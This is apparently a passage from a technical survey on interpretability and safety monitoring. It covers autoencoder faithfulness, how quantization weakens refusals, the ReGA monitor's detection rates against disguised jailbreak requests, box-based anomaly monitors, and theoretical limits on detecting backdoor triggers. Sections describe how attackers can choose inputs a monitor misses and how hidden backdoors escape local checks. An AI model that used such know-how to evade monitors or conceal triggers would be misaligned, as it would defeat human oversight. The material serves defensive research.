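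Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked descriptions from four NLAs that Anthropic had released. For each NLA, over 75% of the claims either had no support in the source text or contradicted it. Even so, a separate model that was given only the descriptions answered classification questions about the text correctly 79% to 86% of the time. The 75% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a claim that correctly reported a suspicion the model hadn't voiced would also count as unsupported.

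Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can identify an activation without describing it correctly, much as a wrong but consistent label can still identify a file. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment by Zhang and Turner that supports this claim. They started one natural language autoencoder on implausible descriptions, and after training it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normally trained one.

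Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed specific claims one at a time in descriptions from a released NLA. Only about 2% of the changes detectably affected reconstruction. The test has low sensitivity, so this figure is a lower bound, but the result suggests that the reconstruction score depends mainly on the description's general topic.

Squared error can also fail to reward a true and informative description. When activations have length one, the smallest average squared error that any reconstructor can achieve from a description is

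2 − 2‖*μ*‖,

where *μ* is the average of the activations that fit the description, and ‖*μ*‖ is its length. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right. Their average is zero, so the smallest error is 2. A description that says "left or right" rules out half the possibilities, but the average is still zero and the error is still 2. Lek and colleagues therefore tried rewarding the verbalizer for helping to predict the whole range of possible activations, which limited the growth in unsupported claims.

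### Interchange interventions

Interchange interventions test whether a network uses its internal states as the abstract model specifies. They test this more directly than measuring reconstruction or comparing outputs, since both can give good results even if the network uses its states differently. The tester runs the network on one input, records part of its internal state, and swaps that part into a run on another input. The tester then makes the corresponding swap in the abstract model. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the abstract model give the same output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes this accuracy as a graded measure of faithfulness.

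The test is based on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complex system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) breaks one main form of it into three operations: leaving out variables, merging variables, and merging the values of a variable, which is what discretization does. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), 100% accuracy means the simple model exactly abstracts the network, and a lower score means it does so approximately.

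Tamkin and colleagues ran a similar test on their 100-state machine. When they replaced one state's feedforward codes with another's, the network's predictions shifted almost entirely to those for the new state. This is strong evidence that the codes affect the network's behavior.

The evidence for NLAs is weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description so that a planned rhyme changed from "rabbit" to "mouse", then added the resulting change in the reconstructed activation to the original activation. This changed Claude Opus 4.6's rhyme about half the time, but replacing the original activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text did not.

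A similar problem affects sparse autoencoders. If a tester edits a feature and then replaces the original activation with the reconstruction, the output may change because of the edit or because of what the reconstruction left out. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding the reconstruction error back so that only the chosen feature changes.

Interchange tests can still miss rare behavior, because the tester has to choose which states to swap. In the two-cell toy network, for example, random swaps would seldom expose the dangerous interval.

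A more basic objection is that a tool for finding a variable in a network can compute the variable itself. Researchers often don't know where a network stores a variable, so they train a reversible function, called an alignment map, to find it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak conditions it can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, alignment maps matched language models with random weights to an algorithm with 100% accuracy, on a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence.

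Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this problem but assumes that the network stores information linearly, which may not be true. A codebook gives the tester less freedom because the codes are fixed before the test.

Swaps can also create internal states that the network would never produce by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often do this. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that the change is harmless if later computation ignores it, but that it can also activate a hidden pathway that produces the expected output and that the network never normally uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case, found by Makelov and colleagues, in which one part of the altered direction tracked a concept but had no effect on the output, while the other part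 could affect the output but was normally inactive. The intervention connected the two parts and changed the answer.

A result like this provides little evidence about how the network handles ordinary inputs. It may still matter for safety, because an unusual or malicious input might activate the same pathway.

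## Does storing numbers at lower precision change safety behavior before ordinary performance?

Lower precision sometimes changes safety behavior first. In some experiments, rounding a language model's numbers changed which harmful requests it refused, while it predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. In others, ordinary performance fell first or collapsed along with safety behavior. The outcome depends on the model, the number of bits, and how the rounding divides the space of internal states.

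### How rounding works

The simplest kind of quantization replaces each number with the nearest of 2^*b* evenly spaced levels, where *b* is the number of bits. The gap between levels, or step size, is

*s* = (largest value − smallest value) / (2^*b* − 1).

To save memory, the computer stores one step size for a whole group of numbers. A single very large number therefore makes the rounding coarser for the others. This matters in language models because a few of their channels (positions in the list of numbers) have much larger values than the rest.

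Suppose two channels share a step size. The first ranges from 0 to 15 and the second from 0 to 1. The model refuses a request when the second channel is above 0.7, so it refuses at 0.8 and answers at 0.6.

| Bits | Step size | Levels left for the small channel | Stored value of 0.6 | Stored value of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.06 | 18 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
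| 3 | 2.14 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At 6 bits and below, the two states fall in the same cell. The model then refuses both requests at 6 and 4 bits, and answers both at 3 bits. If the small channel had its own step size, 4 bits could store 0.6 and 0.8 exactly. Separate step sizes take extra memory, so a common compromise is to use one step size for every 64 channels.

### Rounding the stored activations

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) rounded the vectors in the key-value cache but left the weights at 16 bits. The experiment therefore directly tests what happens when nearby internal states become equal. It covered 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, and 1,894 prompts from five test sets.

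For their main measure, Xu and colleagues took the harmful requests that the 16-bit model refused and calculated the share that the quantized model answered. A separate language model classified each response as a refusal or not, and its labels matched human labels on 94% of 200 responses. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. The table gives some of their results on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests.

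| Model | Bits | Perplexity relative to 16 bits | Refusals that became answers | Overall refusal rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 1.03× | 15.2% | 63.1%, 61.9% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 4 | 1.03× | 5.4% | 91.9%, 88.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 6,900× | 90.3% | 99.0%, 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3 | 4.8× | 1.7% | 93.1%, 96.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 9.1× | 51.6% | 93.8%, 47.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 1.5× | 0.8% | 99.0%, 98.3% |
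| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 335× | 91.8% | 99.0%, 8.1% |

Mistral-7B is the clearest case of safety behavior changing first. At 4 bits its perplexity was almost normal, but it answered 15.2% of the requests it had refused. Its overall refusal rate barely moved because it also began refusing requests it used to answer. The percentages imply that it lost about 50 refusals and gained about 44, so it answered only about six more harmful requests in total, which is much less alarming than 15.2% suggests. Still, the original and 4-bit versions disagreed on whether to refuse 18% of the requests, and you couldn't have seen this from perplexity or the overall refusal rate.

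In Gemma-2 and LLaMA-3.1, ordinary performance fell first. At 3 bits, LLaMA-3.1's perplexity was almost five times normal, but the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals. Gemma-2 lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. But at 2 bits its perplexity was 335 times normal, so even a basic quality check would have caught the problem.

Qwen-2.5-7B got worse at an ordinary task even at 8 bits. The share of prompts on which it followed every formatting instruction fell from 69.5% to 59.9%, while it lost 0.2% of its AdvBench refusals. At 4 bits, its refusals no longer separated harmful requests from harmless ones. On a test set that includes safe requests with alarming wording, it refused 97.2% of the safe requests, up from 4.8%, and answered 60.4% of the unsafe ones it had previously refused.

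By a rough standard, safety changes first when a model loses more than 5% of its refusals while its perplexity stays within 5% of normal. This happened in two of the 11 models on AdvBench and in four on HarmBench, a set of 320 harmful requests. The models refused far fewer HarmBench requests to begin with, which suggests that more of those requests were borderline. Mixtral-8x7B lost 10% of its HarmBench refusals at 8 bits, with no measurable change in perplexity.

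The damage depends on the number format as well as the number of bits. Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM, a common system for serving language models, with two 8-bit floating-point formats. The model lost 7.1% of its refusals in one format and 30.3% in the other, which keeps fewer significant digits. With evenly spaced 8-bit levels, it had lost 0.2%.

### Why some refusals are fragile

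Xu and colleagues explain the gap between perplexity and refusals with a signal-to-noise argument. Earlier research found that refusal depends on a small number of directions in activation space. Suppose rounding adds the same amount of noise in every direction. Let *α* be the average energy (squared size) of the activation along the refusal directions, divided by its average energy along all directions. Then

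signal-to-noise ratio for refusal = *α* × signal-to-noise ratio overall.

For example, if the average direction has 100 times as much energy as the noise and *α* is 0.01, the refusal signal is only as strong as the noise. Perplexity could still be nearly normal because prediction uses many stronger directions. Refusal directions are fragile only if they carry less energy than average, however few there are.

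Xu and colleagues suggest that *α* lies between 0.001 and 0.01. They did not measure it, but chose the range because it would explain the gap they observed. Their tests of KIVI are better evidence that the location of the rounding error matters more than its total size. KIVI is a quantization method that gives each channel of the cache's key vectors its own step size. With LLaMA-3.1 at 2 bits, it cut the share of lost refusals from 58.1% to 17.6%, although the average squared rounding error hardly changed. With Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits, the share fell from 90.3% to 13.8% even though the error rose by about a third.

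A simple model could explain why refusals collapse suddenly as precision falls. Suppose a model refuses when a score is above a threshold, and rounding adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ* to that score. If a prompt's score is above the threshold by a margin *m*, the chance that the refusal becomes an answer is Φ(−*m*/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This chance is 0.1% when *m* is three times *σ*, and 16% when they are equal. If most prompts have similar margins, many refusals start to fail at about the same precision.

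This model can explain why a collapse starts suddenly, but not how large some collapses were. Noise centered on zero strengthens a refusal as often as it weakens one, so the chance that it turns a refusal into an answer can never exceed 50%. Gemma-2 lost 91.8% of its refusals, which requires a systematic shift toward answering.

### Diagnosing and repairing the damage

Xu and colleagues distinguish three ways in which rounding can damage refusals:

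- The refusal signal is in small channels that share a step size with a much larger one, as in the two-channel example.
- The refusal signal is in the large channels themselves, so giving the small channels finer steps does not help.
- The refusal signal is spread over many layers, and small losses in each layer add up.

Their diagnostic starts by rounding one layer at a time to 3 bits, to find the layer where rounding costs the most refusals. It then compares a single step size for that whole layer with a separate step size for each channel:

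per-channel reduction = 1 − (refusals lost with separate step sizes) / (refusals lost with one step size).

A score near 100% means the refusal signal was in small channels and separate step sizes restore it. A score near zero means the signal was in large channels. Gemma-2 scored 100% and Qwen-2.5-7B scored 54.5%. No model scored below 50%, so the study has no clear example of a refusal signal that lies entirely in large channels.

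The best repair differed by model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, rounding the first layer alone removed 68.8% of refusals on a smaller set of prompts. Keeping the cache for the first two of its 28 layers at 16 bits cut the share of refusals lost on AdvBench at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9%, and used 7% more memory for the cache. For Gemma-2 at 2 bits, using a separate step size for each group of 64 channels cut the losses from 91.8% to 2.7%. The same repair only reduced Mistral-7B's losses from 15.2% to 7.3%. In that model, 12 of the 32 layers each removed more than 10% of refusals when rounded alone.

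The diagnostic takes about 35 minutes of GPU time. Its recommended repair reduced the losses in all nine main models and in a tenth model from a family that Xu and colleagues had not used to develop the diagnostic. The diagnostic is less reliable at predicting how much a repair will help. For example, DeepSeek-7B scored 87.5%, but KIVI recovered only 22% of the model's lost refusals at 2 bits.

Some repairs can also make a model lose more refusals. Mixing the channels before rounding spreads the large values more evenly. At 2 bits, this restored all the refusals Gemma-2 had lost, but raised the share of refusals Qwen-2.5-7B lost from 80.2% to 92.4%.

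### Do quality scores predict safety?

Most research on quantization and safety rounds the weights, not the activations, but it still tests whether good average performance can hide harmful changes.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found early evidence that it can. They compared groups of 30 image classifiers before and after compression. With one form of 8-bit quantization, average accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, fell only from 76.68% to 76.46%. But for 119 of the 1,000 classes, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average.

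About 50 classes would pass the significance test by chance. With 16-bit rounding, which should change very little, 58 passed. The 8-bit result is well above chance. But the most common prediction changed for about 2,100 images at 8 bits and about 2,000 at 16 bits, so most of those images were probably borderline cases that quantization did not specifically harm.

Hooker and colleagues found that pruning, which removes weights, did far more uneven damage than quantization. Removing 90% of the weights significantly affected 637 classes. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) describes a similar contrast in language models, where refusals shifted gradually under quantization but collapsed under pruning.

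For language models, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) is the most direct test of whether quality scores indicate safety. It covers 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Kadadekar looked for "hidden-danger" cases, in which refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten percentage points while quality improved or fell by no more than two.

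| Format | Combinations tested | Hidden-danger cases |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF, about 4 to 8 bits | 22 | 0 |
| GGUF, about 2 to 3 bits | 12 | 2 |
| AWQ and GPTQ, 4 bits | 11 | 7 |

GGUF is a family of formats common on personal computers, while AWQ and GPTQ are methods that use sample text to reduce the damage from rounding. In the worst case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 68 percentage points under GPTQ, while its quality score rose by 8.5 points. That score measures how closely answers resemble reference texts, so it is only a rough guide to ordinary ability. By contrast, GGUF at about 4 bits produced no hidden-danger cases.

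Kadadekar also correlated every quality measure with every safety measure within each model. All 36 pairs had positive correlations in some models and negative correlations in others. Each correlation was calculated from only a few formats, so some of the changes in sign may be due to chance. The hidden-danger cases are stronger evidence against using quality scores to screen for safety. None of them changed when a second language model relabeled 11,470 responses.

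A screen based on the opening words of refusals did better. It flagged all nine hidden-danger cases and one near miss, and marked about half of the quantized versions as low risk. But Kadadekar chose the cutoff using the same data, so the screen needs testing on other models.

*Q-resafe* (2025) had already reported a similar but smaller gap with AWQ. The success rate of attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 29.8% to 39.1% at 8 bits and 42.4% at 4 bits, with answers sampled at high randomness. Scores on ordinary tasks fell by 0.1 to 3.0 points.

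### Which behaviors change first?

Answering "unknown" when the text lacks the needed information is one behavior that changes early. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, gave three models 12,148 questions that invite a stereotyped answer. The text never contains enough information, so the right answer is always "unknown". They asked each question five times at each precision. Among the questions on which the 16-bit model had never chosen the stereotype, they counted how many drew a stereotyped answer at least once after quantization.

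| Model | New stereotyped answers at 4 bits | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits | New stereotyped answers at 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.2% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.6% | 2.8% | 17.7% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.4% | 10.5% | 21.1% | 83.3% |

Perplexity poorly indicated how much the answers changed. At 4 bits, Mistral had the smallest rise in perplexity but the most new stereotyped answers. At 3 bits, though, where the answers changed most, perplexity rose by at least 10% in all three models, enough to give a clear warning.

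The measure can overstate the harm because it includes only questions that initially had no stereotyped answers, so it can only go up. But it stayed below 1% in every model at 8 bits, so chance probably explains little of the increase. Questions that had almost always drawn the stereotype did so less often at 3 bits. Overall, stereotyped answers still rose from 17.5% at 16 bits to 24.2% at 3 bits, and "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%.

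Truthfulness on simple statements seems more robust to lower precision. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) found that 4-bit models were about as good as 16-bit models at judging whether simple statements were true, while one 2-bit model did up to 40% worse. Prompts that encouraged deception still often changed truthful answers to false ones.

Different safety behaviors can also change by different amounts in the same model. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested Qwen3-4B on four sets of 300 prompts.

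| Behavior | 16 bits | 8 bits | AWQ, 4 bits | Plain 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes along with requests to deceive | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Fulfills harmful requests | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| Follows explicit instructions | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Answers ordinary user requests well | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |

With plain 4-bit rounding, deception rose by 11 percentage points and success on ordinary requests fell by about eight points, while instruction following hardly changed. With AWQ, the model fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original but also followed instructions less well. These differences would not be visible in a single score for "safety" or "quality".

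Many of the differences are too small to be conclusive. If the runs are treated as independent samples, changes of less than about six to eight points could be chance with 300 prompts per test. The rise in deception is clearly larger than that, but the changes in harmful answers are not.

Some apparent safety failures are really a loss of coherence. When Agnihotri and colleagues used plain 4-bit rounding on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share of harmful requests it appeared to fulfill rose from 56.7% to 77.6%. But 42% of its responses were highly repetitive, up from 3%, and its score on a programming test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%.

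They also searched for text that would make 4-bit Qwen3-4B answer harmful requests while the 16-bit version refused them. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, unlike attacks that plant behavior to appear after quantization. They optimized a single suffix on 24 requests and added it to 426 others. The gap between the two versions' harmful-answer rates widened from 8.2 to 13.6 points, mostly because the 16-bit model refused more often. The effect is modest, but it means an attacker can search for inputs on which the two versions disagree.

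### Null and favorable results

Quantization often does little harm. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, tested six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits on 313 harmful requests and 320 safe ones. Rates of harmful answers changed by at most 2.9 percentage points, refusals of harmful requests by at most 3.5, and refusals of safe requests by about one. Some changes were improvements, such as Qwen3-8B refusing more harmful requests and giving fewer harmful answers at 4 bits.

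Qwen3-4B, one of the six models, had a harmful-answer rate of 4.8% at both 16 and 4 bits. Agnihotri and colleagues had measured a rise of 4.3 points in the same model, but with a different 4-bit format, different prompts and a different judge. Neither study reports how many individual answers changed, so small overall changes could hide individual changes that cancel out, as in Mistral-7B.

Prosvirnin and colleagues also tested whether the models' activations distinguished harmful requests from safe ones before the models started to answer. They estimated which words each activation made the model more likely to produce, and checked whether words about risk and refusal were more common for harmful requests. At 4 bits, this separation got clearly worse only in Qwen3-1.7B, where it fell from 0.895 to about 0.854 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). That model's rate of harmful answers also fell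 slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%, so the internal separation can weaken without harmful answers becoming more common.

The language of the test matters too. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) applied five quantization methods to three models and tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic. Safety got worse mainly in Korean and Arabic, so an English test could miss most of the damage. Fairness results were mixed. On one English stereotype test, Qwen-2.5-7B's overall score improved slightly under all five methods.

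Al Hakim and colleagues also reduced the damage by keeping the most safety-relevant weights at 16 bits and rounding the rest to 4. They scored each weight by how sensitive the model's performance on harmful requests and stereotypes was to it, minus a multiple of its importance for general tasks. This protects behavior the analyst already has examples of, but an unknown danger would not affect the scores.

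### From fine grids to coarse cells

Abstract models built for explanation use far fewer cells than even 4-bit quantization. If 4-bit quantization can change refusals, these coarser models might lose even more.

That conclusion holds only if each coarse cell is made up of whole cells from the fine grid. Otherwise, a few well-placed cells can preserve a distinction that a fine grid loses. In the two-channel example, the 6-bit grid has 64 levels for the large channel but only five for the small one, and it merges 0.6 with 0.8. Two cells with a boundary at 0.7 in the small channel preserve the refusal rule exactly. Wei and colleagues' monitoring method is meant to do something similar but, like a probe, it requires examples of the danger.

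A quantized model can also stop refusing even though its internal states still distinguish harmful requests from safe ones. Kadadekar found that the direction associated with refusal barely changed in every AWQ and GPTQ model tested (cosine similarity above 0.97), even when refusals fell sharply. An abstract model that reads those states might still flag the request, so a drop in refusals does not prove that the cells have merged harmful requests with safe ones.

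Good results from quantization are not evidence that coarse cells are safe. An 8-bit cache may preserve nearly all refusals because its cells are extremely small, so its results are weak evidence about a model with 1,000 states. Rounding errors also pass through the network's later layers, which may correct or amplify them. An abstract model that runs beside the network has no such layers, so analysts have to test its cells directly by comparing its output with the network's on each prompt, instead of comparing overall refusal rates.

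## Can adversarially triggered behavior stay hidden inside one discrete state?

Yes, because a high agreement rate only limits how often the abstract model is wrong on ordinary inputs, and an attacker can choose other inputs. If the dangerous interval in the one-dimensional toy network were a million times narrower, the two-cell model with majority labels would agree with the network on 99.9999999% of ordinary inputs, but an attacker who knew an input that led to the interval would get the dangerous output every time.

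Smaller cells help only if they are small enough relative to the dangerous interval. With 1,000 cells, majority labelling caught the danger because one cell matched the interval exactly. If the interval were a tenth as wide, most of that cell would be safe, so the whole cell would be labelled safe and the danger would be missed again. Cautious labelling would flag the cell, but only if someone knew about the danger.

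The attacker needs to know an input that reaches the state. Someone who has planted a trigger, as Souly and colleagues did, already knows one.

### How a discrete-state monitor works

ReGA, the monitor by Wei and colleagues mentioned earlier, checks requests before a language model answers them and conversations afterward. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. Collect 256 safe requests and 64 harmful ones, each with and without a response.
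2. Run the language model on these texts and record its internal states at the middle layer. Principal component analysis then reduces the states to eight directions. Because the examples contrast safe and harmful texts, these directions should largely reflect that difference.
3. Describe each state by its position along the eight directions, and use k-means to sort the states into 32 clusters. A cluster's safety score is the share of its examples that are safe.
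4. Build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The probabilities come from counting how often safe texts move from one cluster to another, token by token.
5. Score a new text by adding the safety scores of its last three clusters and the probabilities of the two moves between them. If the total is below a threshold, the system refuses.

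In one example, which used five clusters instead of three, a request for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities began in a cluster with a safety score of 0.92 and ended in one with a score of 0.12. The cluster scores added up to 3.0. The move between the two clusters had a probability of 0.01, and the probabilities of all four moves added up to 1.8. The total of 4.8 was below the threshold of 5.34, so the monitor flagged the request.

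The Markov chain can also expose a request that the clusters alone would not. A harmful request disguised as a simulation game scored 4.0 out of 5 for its clusters but only 1.0 out of 4 for its moves between clusters, and the monitor flagged it.

### Test scores and attacks

Wei and colleagues tested ReGA on six language models with about seven billion parameters each. The average scores given earlier, 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for conversations, are AUROC values, which measure the chance that ReGA ranks a random harmful input as more dangerous than a random safe one. The test examples were new but came from the same two datasets as the training examples.

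An attacker could still reliably evade a monitor with an AUROC of 0.975. Suppose the monitor ranked 2.5% of harmful inputs as safer than every safe input and ranked the rest perfectly. Its AUROC would be 0.975, but an attacker who used only inputs from that 2.5% would never be caught.

The table shows how often ReGA caught harmful inputs from other sources at two thresholds. One gave the highest accuracy on the training examples, and the other was low enough to pass every safe training example.

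| Test inputs | Caught with the most accurate threshold | Caught with the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Four sets of plain harmful inputs | 87% | 83% |
| Requests disguised by role-playing | 48% | 38% |
| Requests disguised with technical terms | 40% | 32% |
| Requests with misspellings | 40% | 29% |
| WildJailbreak, a varied set of disguised requests | 14% | 9% |

ReGA falsely flagged about 3% of ordinary inputs with the first threshold and 1% with the second. On average, it caught 35% of the attacks with the first threshold and 27% with the second. With the more accurate threshold, the share caught ranged from 7% for Koala to 51% for Llama-2.

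ReGA also missed many undisguised requests of some types. It caught 76% of requests on inappropriate topics and 72% of requests for hate speech, but only 47% of requests for help with crimes and 36% of requests for unqualified advice. These requests came from SorryBench, a set of unsafe prompts that also supplied the role-playing, technical-term and misspelling attacks. Many of the requests were hard to catch even without a disguise, so the disguises explain only part of the drop from 87%.

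### Are the cells to blame?

Discretization may not be the main reason for these misses. Wei and colleagues also trained a small neural network to classify the same internal states without sorting them into cells. On HarmBench, it caught 56% of harmful requests with the more accurate threshold, while ReGA caught 81%. Both let through at least 97% of a set of ordinary conversations. So a few well-placed cells can outperform a continuous classifier, at least when there are few training examples.

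Earlier monitors targeted all kinds of abnormal behavior at once. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tested 180 ways of building an abstract model from a language model's general features. Some used 200 to 600 clusters. Others divided three to ten directions into five to 15 intervals each, which gives between 125 and about 577 billion possible cells. Most cells in the largest grids would stay empty, but Wei and colleagues report that the method still needed up to millions of states.

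The best of the 180 versions distinguished adversarial inputs from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.83, but only about half of the versions showed a statistically significant difference between the two. When Wei and colleagues adapted this approach to detect harmful requests, it caught 21% of those in HarmBench.

ReGA needs far fewer states because it keeps only eight directions, chosen using examples of known harms. This makes it less suited to detecting unknown ones. Souly and colleagues' trigger made models produce gibberish, and training a monitor on harmful requests does not specifically train it to separate the states that produce gibberish from ordinary states. If the two kinds of state differ only along the discarded directions, they will fall in the same cell.

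### Flagging states outside every known cell

A monitor that can detect unfamiliar states doesn't need examples of a danger. K-means alone can't detect them, because it assigns every state to the nearest cluster, however far away. The method in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead surrounds the known states with boxes and leaves the space between the boxes unassigned.

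One monitoring method runs an image classifier on its training images and records the values of the neurons in a chosen layer. For each class, it clusters the values from correctly classified images and draws the smallest box around each cluster, storing each neuron's lowest and highest value. For each new image, the monitor checks whether the values fit a box for the predicted class. If they don't, it warns that the image may be unlike anything in training. The check takes less than a millisecond, even when it covers several layers.

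The monitor never rejects an image used to build it. This prevents some false alarms but is a weakness if the training data were poisoned. If the network has learned to give the poisoned images the attacker's chosen label, they count as correctly classified, so the boxes include their states.

A box can also contain dangerous states that no training input produced. In the toy network, a single box around the ordinary states would run from about 0 to about 1, so it would include the dangerous interval even if no training input had landed there. With more neurons, boxes also include combinations of values that never occurred in training. If two neurons always had equal values in training, anywhere from 0 to 1, the box would still include a state in which one was 0 and the other was 1.

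Henzinger and colleagues tried a tighter shape that also limits how pairs of neurons vary together, which would exclude that state. On handwritten digits, it took 121 seconds, versus two seconds for ordinary boxes. Boxes on four layers also caught more unfamiliar images than the tighter shape on one layer, with fewer false alarms.

They acknowledge that they can't infer anything about an input's class from its state being inside a box, and they suggest running a second detector alongside the first. In their tests, though, adding a check on the classifier's confidence did not clearly improve the results.

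Later versions give more detailed warnings but still depend on the boxes. The monitor in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also records the patterns of misclassified inputs, so it can return "uncertain", which helps with mistakes like those recorded. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) scores an input by counting the values that fall outside each box, across several layers, and taking the count for the closest box. An input that fits completely inside one of the predicted class's boxes still scores zero for that class.

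This method did worse on unfamiliar images that resembled the training data. With a classifier trained on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, the method's AUROC was 0.88 on very different images, such as house numbers and textures, and 0.77 on similar photographs of other objects. Adding earlier layers raised the AUROC on the very different images but lowered it on the similar ones. These tests used ordinary images, and an attacker's inputs could be harder to detect.

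Unfamiliar inputs are also often harmless. One of Song and colleagues' test sets consists of ordinary sentences rewritten in styles such as Shakespearean English, and a monitor that rejected every unfamiliar input would reject these too.

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes how box monitors can support formal verification. If a proof shows that the network behaves safely everywhere inside a box, the monitor only has to detect states outside it.

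### Theoretical limits on detecting backdoors

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when anyone can detect such a trigger as it arrives. They define a game between an attacker and a defender, using functions that answer yes or no:

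1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a share *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

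The defender has a complete description of the function and can test it on other inputs. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could too easily make the backdoor undetectable. Real attackers choose their triggers, so a defense that works in this game may fail in practice.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed success rate is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(*d* · *ε*)),

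where Θ hides a constant factor. Here *d* is the VC dimension of the class of functions, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. Detection is reliable only if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a million.

Rarer backdoors are easier to detect in principle. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from a small sample of the given function's answers, then takes a vote among the learned functions on the suspicious input. If the backdoor is rare enough, most samples miss it, so the vote usually gives the original answer and exposes the change. However, the general version of this method takes exponential time.

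Under cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time defender can detect triggers noticeably better than by guessing for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits. This limit applies to any fast monitor based on internal states, whether or not it uses cells. The proof relies on deliberately scrambled circuits, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce. Christiano and colleagues consider it more plausible that trained models are hard to read in a looser sense.

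### When discrete states do expose a backdoor

Decision trees are a favorable case for detecting backdoors. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until the input reaches a leaf. Each leaf acts as a cell, and every input that reaches it gets the same answer. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender can detect a backdoor just by checking whether the input reaches an unusually deep leaf.

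For example, suppose the altered tree differs from the original on at most one input in 2^40. The trigger reaches one leaf in each tree, and the two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. If the leaves are *a* and *b* questions deep, at least 1/2^(*a*+*b*) of all inputs reach both, so *a* + *b* must be at least 40. If the original tree has 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching one at least 20 questions deep. The trigger's leaf in the original tree is therefore almost certainly less than 20 questions deep, so its leaf in the altered tree must be more than 20 questions deep.

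This works because a leaf cannot contain both safe and dangerous inputs. Cells drawn around a neural network's states have no such guarantee.

An example by Thomas Read, which Christiano and colleagues include, shows how a backdoor can stay hidden even when every local state looks normal. The original formula is "*x*_3 and *x*_4". The altered one is

(((*x*_1 or (*x*_4 and *x*_2)) and *x*_2) or (*x*_4 and *x*_3)) and *x*_3.

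The two versions give different answers only when *x*_1, *x*_2 and *x*_3 are true and *x*_4 is false. The formula extends to any number of variables, and with 41 the two versions differ on one input in about 2.2 trillion. On random inputs, each "and" or "or" in the altered formula still receives each combination of true and false at least one-eighth of the time, so a monitor that checked each step for unusual values would find none.

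Recording the values at all the steps together wouldn't help either, because every input would then produce a unique pattern. But an equivalent formula contains the step "*x*_1 and *x*_2 and … and *x*_40", which is almost never true on random inputs and would reveal the trigger. Detection can therefore depend on how a computation is written, even when its answers don't change.

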